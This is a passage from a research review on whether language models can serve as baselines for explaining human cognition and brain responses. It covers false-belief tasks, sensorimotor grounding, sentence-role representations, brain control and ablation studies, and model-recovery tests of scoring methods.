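The best-developed use of the method concerns false beliefs. Psychologists disagree about whether people's ability to reason about beliefs is innate or comes from experience, including hearing others talk about what people think and know. A language model learns only from language, so researchers can use one to test how much of this ability can be learned that way.

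Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 12 short stories in 16 versions each. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean either watches or is away in the kitchen. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the". The right answer is "basket" if he saw the move and "box" if he didn't. Every version mentions each place twice, so counting mentions would not help, and the team varied which place came first and last.

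For each passage, they took the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two places and calculated

log-odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

If GPT-3 gave "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log-odds would be about 1.1. A positive number counts as an answer of "box". GPT-3 was right on 74.5% of passages, compared with 50% for guessing. The 613 people in the main analysis each completed one passage, and 82.7% of them were right.

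The gap in accuracy depends on which participants are counted. The team recruited 1,156 people online and excluded 513 who failed questions about where the object had been. When the team included these people and dropped only the answers that named neither place, human accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. But the team had planned the exclusions in advance, and most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests that people were not paying attention. The lower figure is probably a worse estimate of what attentive readers can do.

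In the regression, the condition (whether the character saw the move) helped predict people's answers even after accounting for GPT-3's log-odds. Trott and Michaelov's team later calculated how much of the variation between passages each measure explains. The table includes two other experiments, on sentences like "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke", where the condition is how plausible a separate group of people found each meaning of "it".

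| Human response | Other features alone | With the language model's measure | With the condition instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the character will look or thinks the object is | 3% | 33% | 65.5% |
| What "it" refers to | 3.2% | 40.7% | 87.4% |
| Reading time when the next sentence contradicts the likely meaning of "it" | 47.1% | 49.7% | 52.5% |

For false beliefs, a regression with both GPT-3's log-odds and the condition explained about 66% of the variance, hardly more than the condition alone. So the log-odds were useful almost entirely because they partly tracked what the character knew, well enough to account for a little under half of the condition's effect.

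The second row exaggerates how far the language model falls short. One group rated whether it was more plausible that the rock or the vase broke, and another group answered the question "What broke?" Those are nearly the same question, so the ratings should predict the answers extremely well whatever mechanism people use.

### Forty-one models instead of one

GPT-3 was a single model, and its developers had trained it further to follow instructions. Trott and Michaelov's team now advise against using such models as baselines, because the examples of good responses used in this training come from people and add information that is not in ordinary text. When GPT-3 had to produce the missing word itself, the version with the extra training was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the largest version without it.

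Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same passages to 41 models with public weights, including many trained only to predict text. Fourteen of them (34%) gave significantly different probabilities depending on what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best was again 74.5%. OLMo 2 13B without instruction training was among the best models, so GPT-3's result does not seem to depend on that training. The log-odds did not account for the whole human effect in any of the models.

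The study also found an effect that language statistics might fully explain. People were more likely to give the object's old place when the sentence said the character "thinks" it is somewhere than when it said the character looks for it there. Models did the same, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' effects. Writers often use "thinks" for claims that are doubtful or false, so a reader could learn this association from text. By contrast, keeping track of what Sean saw may require building a representation of the situation, which is harder to learn from word patterns.

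The result for "thinks" is less impressive than it sounds. The human effect was −1.02 on the scale the team used, and the models ranged from −11.67 to 1.5, so many possible human effects would have fallen within the models' range. But the human effect of the character's knowledge was larger than every model's, so it is harder to dismiss as chance.

All of these models are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, which might match people on such short passages. A finding that language statistics are insufficient applies only to the models tested so far, and better models can change the result. In 2000 Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson found that people could judge unusual uses of objects, such as drying yourself with a shirt, but a measure based on word statistics could not. When Jones and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3, its surprisal did distinguish sensible uses from silly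 ones. It explained 13% of the variation in people's judgements, while the experimental condition explained about a third.

### A possible cause and the actual cause

If a model accounted for the whole human effect, it would show that language statistics can produce the behaviour, but people might still produce it in another way. Text is partly a record of human reasoning. Writers who understand false beliefs describe characters who look in the wrong place, and a model that learns to predict these stories will imitate the result of their reasoning. The same problem rules out Centaur as a baseline, because it was trained on the kind of human choices that a baseline is supposed to explain.

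If language statistics are enough to produce an effect, the argument for other explanations is weaker. The effect alone cannot show that people have an innate ability or that they simulate scenes, so researchers have to find cases in which these explanations and the statistical one make different predictions.

Researchers also disagree about how strongly a model's score on the false-belief task indicates that it can reason about beliefs. Psychologists have taken success on such tasks as evidence that infants and apes understand beliefs, and applying the same standard to a model would suggest that it does too. Others hold that a system without a body or social life cannot understand beliefs, so a model's success shows that the test is flawed. A third position is that the test works for people but not for models, because models may solve it with shortcuts. Models often fail when researchers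 make small changes to the stories, which supports this view. Trott and Jones's team do not choose between the three positions and recommend testing belief reasoning in many different ways, as researchers on animal minds do.

### What text leaves out

If people learned concepts from language alone, a model trained only on text should capture roughly what people know about a flower. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text before their final training, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others covered how much people experience the thing through each sense, or through actions with each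 part of the body.

The team correlated each model's ratings with those of individual people, and tested whether these correlations were lower than those between two people. The table shows for how many kinds of rating the model's correlations were not significantly lower.

| Model | General qualities (7) | Senses (6) | Actions (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (text) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
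| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models came closest to people on general qualities and furthest from them on actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that people rarely describe movements in text, or that knowledge of actions depends more on having a body. There were 22,730 human pairs for each general quality but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each action, so shortfalls on senses and actions were harder to detect. The team still found more of them, which makes the pattern more convincing.

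The evidence that images helped is weaker. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on ratings related to vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture, and Gemini improved on PaLM similarly. But the newer models also differed in size, training text and much else. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which works only with text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a model can apparently reach GPT-4's level on these ratings without images.

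A low score may also mean that a model has the information but does not use it when asked for a rating. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a finding by Wu, Conde and colleagues that training models on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved their other ratings. The training may have taught the models something new about the senses, or how to express what they had already learned from text. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a great deal, learning from words cannot be clearly separated from learning from the senses.

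The gap also appears with abstract concepts, not only with concrete things like flowers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts and repeated them with 21 language models. It found a large and consistent difference between people and models in how they connect abstract concepts to experience. This is a problem for the idea that people learn abstract words mostly from language, because models should then do best on those words. But the study also found features related to the senses, emotions and social life inside two Gemma 3 models, so here too the models may contain more than appears in their answers.

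### Models that have read too much

GPT-3 learned from more than 200 billion words, which by one estimate is roughly 2,000 times as many as even the most talked-to ten-year-old has heard. Current models have usually learned from far more text, often from images, and then from people's judgments of which answers are better, so their performance no longer shows what a person could learn from language statistics.

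If a model trained on 2,000 times as much language as a child hears accounts for a human effect, a child may still not hear enough to learn it that way. If the model falls short, the case that people use something besides the statistics of language is stronger, because even that much text was not enough. Trott and Michaelov's team therefore recommend starting with the best available model trained only to predict text. If it accounts for the effect, researchers should repeat the test with smaller models trained on a more realistic amount of text.

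The biggest model does not always give the most generous estimate, though, because surprisal from larger models fits reading times worse and can make language statistics look less important than they are. A model may also fall short of people because its network is too small. Among the 41 models, accuracy on the false-belief task rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, while the amount of training text made no significant difference. The adult human cortex has an estimated 150 trillion synapses, about 850 times GPT-3's number of parameters. Synapses and parameters are not equivalent, but a brain might extract more than GPT-3 does from the same sentences.

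Researchers disagree about how much training on human feedback matters. Xu and colleagues think it did not change their main findings, because this kind of training usually penalises a model for moving too far from its earlier predictions. The penalty limits the overall change but can still allow large changes on particular questions. Trott and Michaelov's team prefers to avoid the problem by using models that have had no feedback training and whose training data is public, so that researchers can check whether it included the test items.

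Training a model on 100 million words would remove its advantage in quantity but leave it at a disadvantage, because it would receive only text. Children hear most of their words from people they can see, often about things in front of them, and this may help them learn more from the same sentences.

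## Which experiments can tell shared mechanisms from shared statistics?

Both explanations predict that a language model will do well on ordinary text, where meaning, grammar and predictability vary together, so its success there does little to tell them apart. Researchers learn more from discriminating experiments, which look for cases where the two explanations predict different results.

A model that represents a sentence as the average of its static word embeddings represents "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" identically, because an average doesn't depend on word order. It therefore has to predict the same brain response to both. If readers' responses to the two sentences reliably differ, the model is wrong about how the brain represents sentences, even if it predicts responses to a podcast well.

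Well-chosen sentences can make a false model much easier to rule out. Suppose the true model of a brain area reaches a correlation of 0.32 with the recordings, and a false model's predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the true model's. The false model will then score about 0.95 × 0.32, or 0.304, and telling 0.304 from 0.32 takes a great deal of data. If researchers can find sentences on which the two models' predictions are uncorrelated, the false model's expected score falls to zero. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia University, discusses the search for such disagreements in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). Schönmann's team used the same logic when they analysed sound recordings, which cannot predict words, as did Liu and Ding when they gave Centaur misleading instructions.

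### The same words in different roles

For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote 108 sentences that separate shared words from shared meaning. The sentences form six sets of 18, each based on one sentence such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". In some variations the cameraman sells the equipment instead. Others describe the same event in more detail, as when the cameraman "begrudgingly" brings "awkward" equipment up from the basement. The critical variations keep most of the words but change their roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

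Thirty people read the sentences in a high-resolution fMRI scanner, most seeing each sentence four times. Fodor's team used representational similarity analysis to compare several models with the responses in the brain's language regions, controlling for sentence length. In 918 of the 5,778 sentence pairs, both sentences came from the same set and so had many words in common.

The simplest model averaged static embeddings. The transformer score was an average over five systems, including BERT-style models and an embedding model from OpenAI. A third approach parsed each sentence into a graph of who did what, and counted the links two graphs shared. The last, a hybrid, used GPT-4 to label the role of each part of the sentence, such as the agent (whoever acts) or the patient (whoever the action affects). It then compared the static embeddings of parts with the same role.

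Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, the averaged embeddings and the transformers matched the brain data almost equally well; their correlations differed by only 0.001. Most of those pairs have few words in common, so a model can tell the sentences apart by their words alone. On the 918 pairs with shared words, the models differed in how well they matched the brain data. The table also shows how well each model matched similarity ratings that 502 other people gave online.

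| How the model represents a sentence | Correlation with language regions | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of who did what | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Static embeddings compared role by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

A negative correlation means that the pairs a model treats as most alike tended to produce less similar brain responses. Swapped pairs cause this because they share nearly all their words, so the averaged embeddings make them almost identical, but readers' brains responded to them fairly differently. The team had preregistered a prediction that the hybrid would do better than the transformers, and the transformers better than the averaged embeddings. They conclude that transformers do not combine word meaning and sentence structure as the brain does. They suggest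 that when transformers beat static embeddings on ordinary text, it may be because transformers handle ambiguous words better.

The human ratings complicate this conclusion because they had a correlation of about zero with the brain data on the 918 pairs, even though the raters agreed closely with one another. A model that reproduced people's judgements of meaning perfectly would therefore also have matched the brain data badly. Fodor's team think the tasks may have differed too much, since the raters compared two sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read one at a time. Until someone finds the reason, it is uncertain how far the brain similarities reflect what the sentences meant to the readers.

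A transformer can also work out things about a sentence that its embedding mostly doesn't reflect. When the team asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 on the 918 pairs, a higher correlation than any model in the table. The hybrid, which matched the brain best, depends on GPT-4 to identify the roles.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, looked for representations of who acts on whom inside four models trained only to predict words, including BERT and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They wrote 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". Each had a passive version, "the author was saved by the lawyer", which describes the same event, and a swapped version, "the author saved the lawyer", which describes the opposite one. In the models' embeddings, the original was closer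 to the swapped version than to the passive one, the reverse of what we would expect if meaning dominated the embeddings.

That is a demanding test, because the embeddings had to reflect roles more strongly than sentence form. Denning's team therefore ran a second experiment with more kinds of sentence, and found little evidence that any smaller part of the embeddings tracked the roles. But some attention heads, a transformer's parallel sets of attention weights, reliably tracked who did what to whom, whatever the form of the sentence. The models extract the roles, but this information has little influence on the embeddings.

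Most brain studies use those embeddings. For ordinary text, the embeddings could predict brain activity well without representing roles as people do, because the words alone often reveal who did what, as with "dog", "chew" and "bone". Supporters of a shared mechanism can reply that the similarity to the brain may lie in the attention heads. Comparing the outputs of those heads with brain responses to sentences with swapped roles would test that reply directly.

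### Sentences chosen to drive or suppress the brain

Researchers can also use a model's predictions to choose the stimuli. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) recorded fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences and fitted an encoding model, based on GPT embeddings, that predicted how strongly the language network responded to each one. They then searched for new sentences predicted to produce unusually strong or weak responses. According to the trade magazine EL Gazette, they chose two sets of 250 from a collection of 1.8 million. In new participants, the "drive" sentences raised activity in the language network and the "suppress" sentences lowered it.

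Tuckute and colleagues give "I'm progressive and you fall right" as a sentence that strongly activates the language network. It is close to normal English, but hardly anyone would expect its words. This fits their analysis of eleven sentence properties, which identified surprisal and well-formedness as the main influences on how strongly the network responds.

The experiment by Tuckute's team is stronger evidence than a high brain score on a podcast. The team chose the sentences and tested them on new people, so slow drift in the original recordings could not have produced the difference in brain responses. The sentences were also extreme cases, where a relation that roughly holds for ordinary sentences could easily have failed.

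Control does not require a very accurate model, though, because a modest correlation can produce a large effect when there are enough sentences to search. Suppose the predictions for 1.8 million sentences follow a bell curve and a team takes the 250 highest, which will average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the predictions correlate at only 0.3 with the true responses, and the relation still holds at the extremes, the true responses to those sentences will average 0.3 × 3.9, or about 1.2, standard deviations above the mean.

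A model can also control brain responses without sharing the brain's mechanism. If surprisal and well-formedness largely determine the strength of the response, a model needs only to register those two properties to find effective sentences. Surprisal is a statistic of text, so we would also expect Tuckute's result if models only capture regularities in text. A more discriminating experiment would also select sentences with a rival method, such as a simple formula containing only surprisal and well-formedness. If those sentences worked equally well, the result would not be evidence about the details of GPT's processing.

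Vision researchers have run this kind of test. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was also trained to resist small distortions designed to fool such networks. Both predicted almost equally well how neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps to recognise objects, would respond to natural images.

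The team then altered images in steps that each network predicted would raise or lower a neuron's firing by a set amount, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The neurons' firing matched the robust network's predictions closely and the ordinary network's much less. The robust network's alterations tended to strengthen the outlines of objects, such as the curves of a face, while the ordinary network's mostly changed textures such as fur. The group's later work, in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), used images meant to produce 11 different firing rates, some far outside a neuron's normal range. Leading models that had seemed equally good at prediction differed on this test too.

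A model can fail such a test even if its features are right. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* explains how errors in the regression weights can make a good predictor a poor controller. If natural images hardly vary along some direction in the model's features, they provide little information about the weight for that direction. An error in that weight doesn't matter when the test images are also natural, but it does for images created to lie far along that direction. The size of the errors depends on the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the neurons. Language studies would face the same problem, since embeddings often have more features than there are sentences in the recordings.

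### Changing the model

Experimenters can alter a language model in ways they could not alter a person's brain. In The Transmitter, Toneva argues that neuroscientists should treat AI models as model organisms, which researchers can perturb to see what changes.

One approach uses a localiser, the method neuroscientists use to find a person's language regions by comparing brain responses to sentences and nonwords. In 2025 AlKhamissi and colleagues applied it to the units inside language models, then removed the units it identified. According to Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, the activity of these units resembled brain activity, and the units had a causal role in the model's performance.

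The effect of removing language-selective units links the brain match to what the model can do, which a brain score alone cannot. But the localiser selects units that respond to sentences, so removing them should affect language. A unit that only tracked how well each word fits the usual patterns of English would also respond more to sentences than to nonwords, so shared mechanisms and shared statistics both predict this result.

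Merlin and Toneva, who found that models with a poor brain match do worse on language tasks, changed the match directly. They took small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, and two sets of fMRI recordings, one of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and one of six people reading radio stories. They then trained the models further with two goals:

total loss = 0.1 × word-prediction loss + 10 × brain-prediction loss

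For the second goal, an added output layer learned to predict the fMRI recordings from the model's embeddings. Training reversed that layer's error signal before it reached the rest of the network, so the rest of the network changed in ways that made the recordings harder to predict. The numbers 0.1 and 10 balance the two goals.

Any further training can damage a model, so Merlin and Toneva trained a second copy the same way but with the fMRI images in shuffled order. Shuffling breaks the connection between text and brain, so the training has nothing systematic to remove. They compared the two copies only if both predicted words about equally well and the first had a significantly poorer brain match. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* recordings, the copies met both conditions for six of the eight participants.

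They then trained simple classifiers on the models' embeddings for more than 200 language datasets, with tasks such as identifying parts of speech or working out which words refer to the same thing. The models with the poor brain match had their largest losses on meaning and grammar. The overall drop was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it just missed statistical significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the radio stories, where the training had lowered the brain match less. When the researchers instead trained models to predict the brain better, performance rose in every area of language they tested.

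The training removes whatever helps predict the recordings, and word meaning is a large part of that. A model that loses this information will do badly on language tests, whether or not it processes words as people do. The shuffled copy does not control for this, because its training doesn't push it to give up word meanings. A stricter experiment would first subtract from the recordings everything that sentence length, word position and static embeddings can predict, and then train the model against the rest. If the model's language scores still fell, the model must have lost something beyond the meanings of single words.

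Pinier and colleagues tested whether the parts of a model that most resemble the brain are the parts it uses to solve the task. They had earlier recorded EEG and eye movements while people completed sequences of icons. Each sequence followed one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, in which the next element is B. They gave 17 language models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, versions of these sequences made of words or symbols. For example, an AAABAAA sequence could be "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk".

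Every attention head got two scores. The brain score measured whether the head's output distinguished the eight patterns in the same way as EEG signals from the front of the scalp. The patching score measured how much the head contributed to the right answer. To compute the patching score, the researchers scrambled a prompt to remove its pattern, inserted the head's output from intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

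The heads' patching scores and brain-likeness scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017 across the 17 models. The team then switched off heads from the highest score down and compared the damage with the effect of switching off the same number of random heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, about 2% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the most brain-like heads did about as much damage as removing random ones.

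Across all 17 models, removing the brain-like heads lowered performance on average by up to 12.8 percentage points more than removing random heads. The figure for the heads with the highest patching scores was 42.6 points, which is high partly because the team had chosen those heads for their effect on this task. Random heads are the fairer comparison, and by that standard the brain-like heads mattered a little in 15 of the 17 models.

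Pinier's team examined the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama 3.1 70B and found that nine attended most to the odd element out, such as the single B in AAABAAA. Every model had heads like these, and their attention followed where people had looked. Yet switching them off usually reduced accuracy less than switching off random heads. Llama 3.1 70B was still 63.5% accurate without 800 of them, but typically fell below 50% without 800 random heads. The team concludes that the brain match mainly reflects how a model reads the sequence, and only weakly how it solves the problem.

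Noise in the brain scores may have hidden part of the connection. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads. Even if no head resembled the brain, the best of 5,120 independent heads would reach a correlation of about 0.6 by chance, so some of the highest-ranked heads may not resemble the brain at all. The EEG may also reflect people noticing the odd element more than working out the pattern, and there is no reason to expect a head that matches the noticing to be important for the answer. Still, this is a clear case in which selecting heads by their resemblance to human data picked out the wrong parts of the model.

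The result is compatible with Merlin and Toneva's, because their training could change information that is spread across the whole network, while Pinier's team removed individual attention heads. The tasks were also very different, since completing AAABAAA requires little knowledge of language.

### Where the match breaks down

Most studies report a model's average accuracy in predicting brain activity, but its errors can also be informative. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences for which GPT-2 XL predicted MEG recordings poorly. Eight people had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, four had read the next chapter, and one more person had listened to six radio stories. To reduce noise, the team combined the readers' recordings and averaged the listener's responses to repeated stories.

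The researchers calculated the error for every word, then took the 100 sentences with the worst predictions and 100 with good ones. Because the differences were hard to see by reading, they had GPT-3 propose descriptions of how the two groups differed, and used another language model to check each description against other sentences. The best descriptions of the badly predicted sentences mostly concerned emotions and social life, or physical interaction with the surroundings. The radio stories gave similar themes. Ten people then compared sentences from the two groups and generally agreed that the leading descriptions fitted the badly predicted sentences better.

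Next, Zhou's team trained GPT-2 XL on multiple-choice questions, one set about people's feelings and another about everyday physical tasks. Both kinds of training improved the model's predictions of brain activity between about 50 and 300 milliseconds after a word. The gain was larger for words that raters had marked as social or physical, which suggests that the original model lacked some of the relevant knowledge.

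Other causes could have contributed to the poor predictions. The study used squared error, which grows with the size of the response. If an emotional sentence produces a response twice as large as usual and the model captures the same share of it, the squared error is four times as large. GPT-2 XL also received only the 19 words before each word, so it had little information about the characters, while readers remembered the story. The training on feelings may have taught the model more about the statistical patterns in how people write about them, so the improvement does not favour either explanation.

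Zhou and colleagues point out that their method can find only what the recordings contain and the model lacks. To find what the model contains and the brain lacks, researchers have to predict in the opposite direction, from the brain to the model. Suppose a model has four units, each tracking one independent feature of a stimulus, and a brain area responds only to the first two features. The units predict the brain area perfectly, but the brain area predicts two of the units perfectly and the other two not at all, so its average score is 50%.

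Kohitij Kar, Sabine Muzellec and colleagues at York University in Toronto made this comparison in vision. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object against varied backgrounds, and 300 more in other styles such as drawings, according to the university's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Their preprint, *Reverse Predictivity*, reports that models explained about 50% of the variance in neurons of the macaque inferior temporal cortex, but the neurons could not predict many of the models' units. One monkey's neurons predicted another's equally well in both directions, so the method itself does not cause the imbalance.

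The units that the neurons could predict were also better at predicting behaviour. Dodaro (2026), in *CIAN Seminars*, reports from a talk by Muzellec that some changes, such as making a model larger or optimising it for a single task, improved the usual score but lowered the reverse score. A model can therefore get better at predicting the brain while a growing share of what it does has no counterpart there. Brain scores for language models also rise with model size, so the same could be happening in them.

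A low reverse score does not always mean that the brain lacks the information, because a linear regression may be unable to extract it. In *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), researchers changed how a vision model's activity was spread across its dimensions. This nearly eliminated the difference between the scores in the two directions for the units that model and brain had in common. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) uses repeated fMRI recordings to find which parts of a person's response to images are reproducible, then checks which of those parts each model can predict, with another person's brain activity as the standard of comparison. It found that overall accuracy can hide mismatches between model and brain.

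These reverse tests used images and would be harder to apply to language. Recordings of people listening or reading are noisy, and Paris and Finn needed only about 20 dimensions of an embedding to predict the podcast recordings as well as the full embedding did. The recordings would probably predict most of the other dimensions poorly, but coarse measurement could explain that as easily as a real difference. A model may also do more than the brain area under study. For example, recordings from the language regions may fail to predict any units that store facts about Elvis Presley, even if the model handles grammar exactly as people do. A fair test for language would need recordings from the whole brain and would have to compare the reverse score with how well one person's recordings predict another's.

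## Can a score identify the right model when it is among the candidates?

Researchers who rank models by how well they predict people usually treat the highest-scoring model as the one most like people. They cannot check this with real data, because nobody knows which model is right, but they can test the method on artificial data. In a model recovery test, they have one candidate generate responses in place of a person or brain, then run the usual comparison on those responses with every candidate, including the one that produced them. If the method works, that candidate should score highest. They repeat this with each candidate and count how often the right one scores highest. With twenty candidates, guessing would be right 5% of the time.

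### A known network in place of the brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this for vision in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They first compared fifteen image-recognition networks with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex and found that very different designs scored almost the same in three of four areas. Either the designs were equally good models of the monkey's brain, or the score could not distinguish them.

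Han's team therefore replaced the monkey with a network. Six designs served in turn as the "brain", including ResNet18 (which passes an image once through a stack of filters), CORnet-S (which also feeds signals back) and a transformer for images. The team recorded up to 3,000 units in each layer while the network processed 3,200 images, then used ridge regression to predict those units' responses from all six designs. The matching candidate was usually a copy of the same design trained from different random starting weights. The recordings contained no noise, which made the test much easier than one on a real brain.

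The right design scored highest for most layers, but not for several layers of three networks. For some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S scored highest. CORnet-S has feedback connections, so a neuroscientist who relied on the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has them too. The score identified the right design better with realistic images than with images of texture and noise.

The team also tested whether the score could be used to identify the general type of network when the exact design was not among the candidates. They compared 12 filter-based networks and 14 transformers with three target networks. In ten of the target layers, the regression scores of the two types did not differ significantly.

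Another result suggests that higher scores would not help much. AlexNet, an older filter-based network, predicted the monkey's neurons about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. The monkey's visual system is not an AlexNet, so a score at that level cannot show that two systems have the same design.

### Why a fitted map blurs differences

Part of the problem comes from the regression. Two systems can carry the same information in different forms, and a fitted linear map can turn one form into the other. Suppose system A represents an animal by its size and its danger, while system B represents it by two mixtures of the same properties:

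| Animal | A: size | A: danger | B: size + danger | B: size + 2 × danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wasp | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

B has no feature for size, but a regression can recover size by doubling B's first feature and subtracting the second. For the sheep, this gives 10 − 6 = 4. Subtracting the first feature from the second gives the danger. A and B can therefore predict a voxel equally well if its response is any weighted sum of size and danger.

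The two systems still group the animals differently. In A, the mouse and the wasp are closest, at a distance of 2, so the sheep is the odd one out. In B, the sheep and the wasp are closest, at a distance of about 1.4, so the mouse is the odd one out. If people pick the sheep, only A matches their choice. But if researchers first fit a map from B's features to people's choices, B will match it too.

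Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that some scores are identical for all models with at least as many independent features as there are data points. This is true of any score that stays the same when researchers replace a model's features with reversible mixtures of them. One example is the fit of ordinary regression without a penalty, scored on the same data used to fit it.

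The theorem does not apply to ridge regression scored on held-out data, because ridge penalizes some mixtures more than others. To recover size, A needs weights of 1 and 0, while B needs 2 and −1, so B's penalty is five times as large. This gives A an advantage when data are scarce, but the advantage shrinks as the data grow and the penalty matters less.

A score with no fitted weights, such as the centred kernel alignment (CKA) that Kornblith's team recommended, avoids the problem. Like representational similarity analysis, CKA measures how similar the items are to one another within each system, then compares the two systems. In the test by Han and colleagues, CKA gave the right design the highest score for every target, though some wrong designs came close.

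Such a score can also be too strict. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two systems that compute the same function can have a low CKA, for example because one has rescaled or duplicated some features. If a third system stored an animal's size ten times and its danger once, the distances between animals would mostly reflect size, even though the system would contain the same information as A.

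### Twenty models and 4.5 million choices

The most thorough recovery test, in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025), used human behaviour from THINGS, a public collection of 4.7 million judgements. In each trial, a person saw three photographs of objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out.

Avitan and Golan took 20 image networks that differed in design and training. From each they extracted a table X, with one row per photograph and one column per feature, and multiplied it by a fitted table of weights W. The similarity S between two photographs is the sum of the products of their transformed features. The probability that photograph a is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

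P(a is odd) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

T sets how random the choices are. If *b* and *c* have a similarity of 2, the other pairs have a similarity of 1 and T is 1, the model picks *a* 58% of the time. As T grows, this probability falls towards one third.

Avitan and Golan first fitted W for each network to about 4.5 million of the human judgements. One person's choice matched the majority choice of 29 others only 67.8% of the time, so the researchers adjusted T until each network's choices were as variable as people's. If the artificial choices were less random, the recovery test would be unrealistically easy.

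Avitan and Golan then used each of the 20 fitted networks to simulate the human participants' choices about new sets of three photographs. They fitted a new W to these simulated choices for each of the 20 original networks, including the one that had produced the choices, and tested the networks on photographs not used for fitting. They ran this procedure 600 times for each of 18 amounts of data.

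With a few thousand judgements, the right network scored highest less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, more than most experiments collect, it scored highest less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time.

Neither extra weights nor similarity between the networks accounted for the errors. Networks with more features have more weights in W, which might let them fit anything, but reducing every network to 500 features did not improve recovery. The networks might also have been too alike to tell apart, so Avitan and Golan added ten more and checked only whether the winning network had the right kind of training (labelled images, unlabelled images, or images paired with text). It did 73.7% of the time with the largest amount of data. The winner had the right type of design, filter-based or transformer, 70.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for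 guessing.

The errors also followed a pattern. A version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, often got the best score when another network had produced the data. CLIP's features were already close to human judgements, so the fitted map changed them little. The networks most often misidentified had started far from human judgements, and fitting had changed them a lot. After that much change, a network's choices look human, and a network that started closer to people can predict them more easily than the network that produced them.

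A stricter map made the right network easier to identify but made predictions less accurate. The table shows how well the 20 networks predicted the real human choices under four kinds of map. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Map fitted to each network | Weights for a network with 1,000 features | Worst network | Average | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.9% | 43.2% | 53.7% |
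| One weight per feature | 1,000 | 39.9% | 49.4% | 55.8% |
| Mixture of all features into 30 new ones | 30,000 | 51.2% | 55.7% | 59.4% |
| Full map | 1,000,000 | 50.7% | 55.5% | 59.6% |

Without a map, the best network scores 17 percentage points higher than the worst. With the full map, the gap is 9 points, and nine of the networks score within about 1.2 points of one another. The flexible maps give the best predictions, but they also make the networks hardest to tell apart.

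### How far this carries over to language

Neither team tested language models or brain recordings of people listening or reading, but there is good reason to expect a similar problem there. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that 22 of 25 recent studies of language models and the brain used an encoding model with a fitted linear map. Such a map can extract useful information from many different forms. If about 20 directions in the embedding are enough, as Paris and Finn found for the podcast, two models could differ in everything else and still get the same score.

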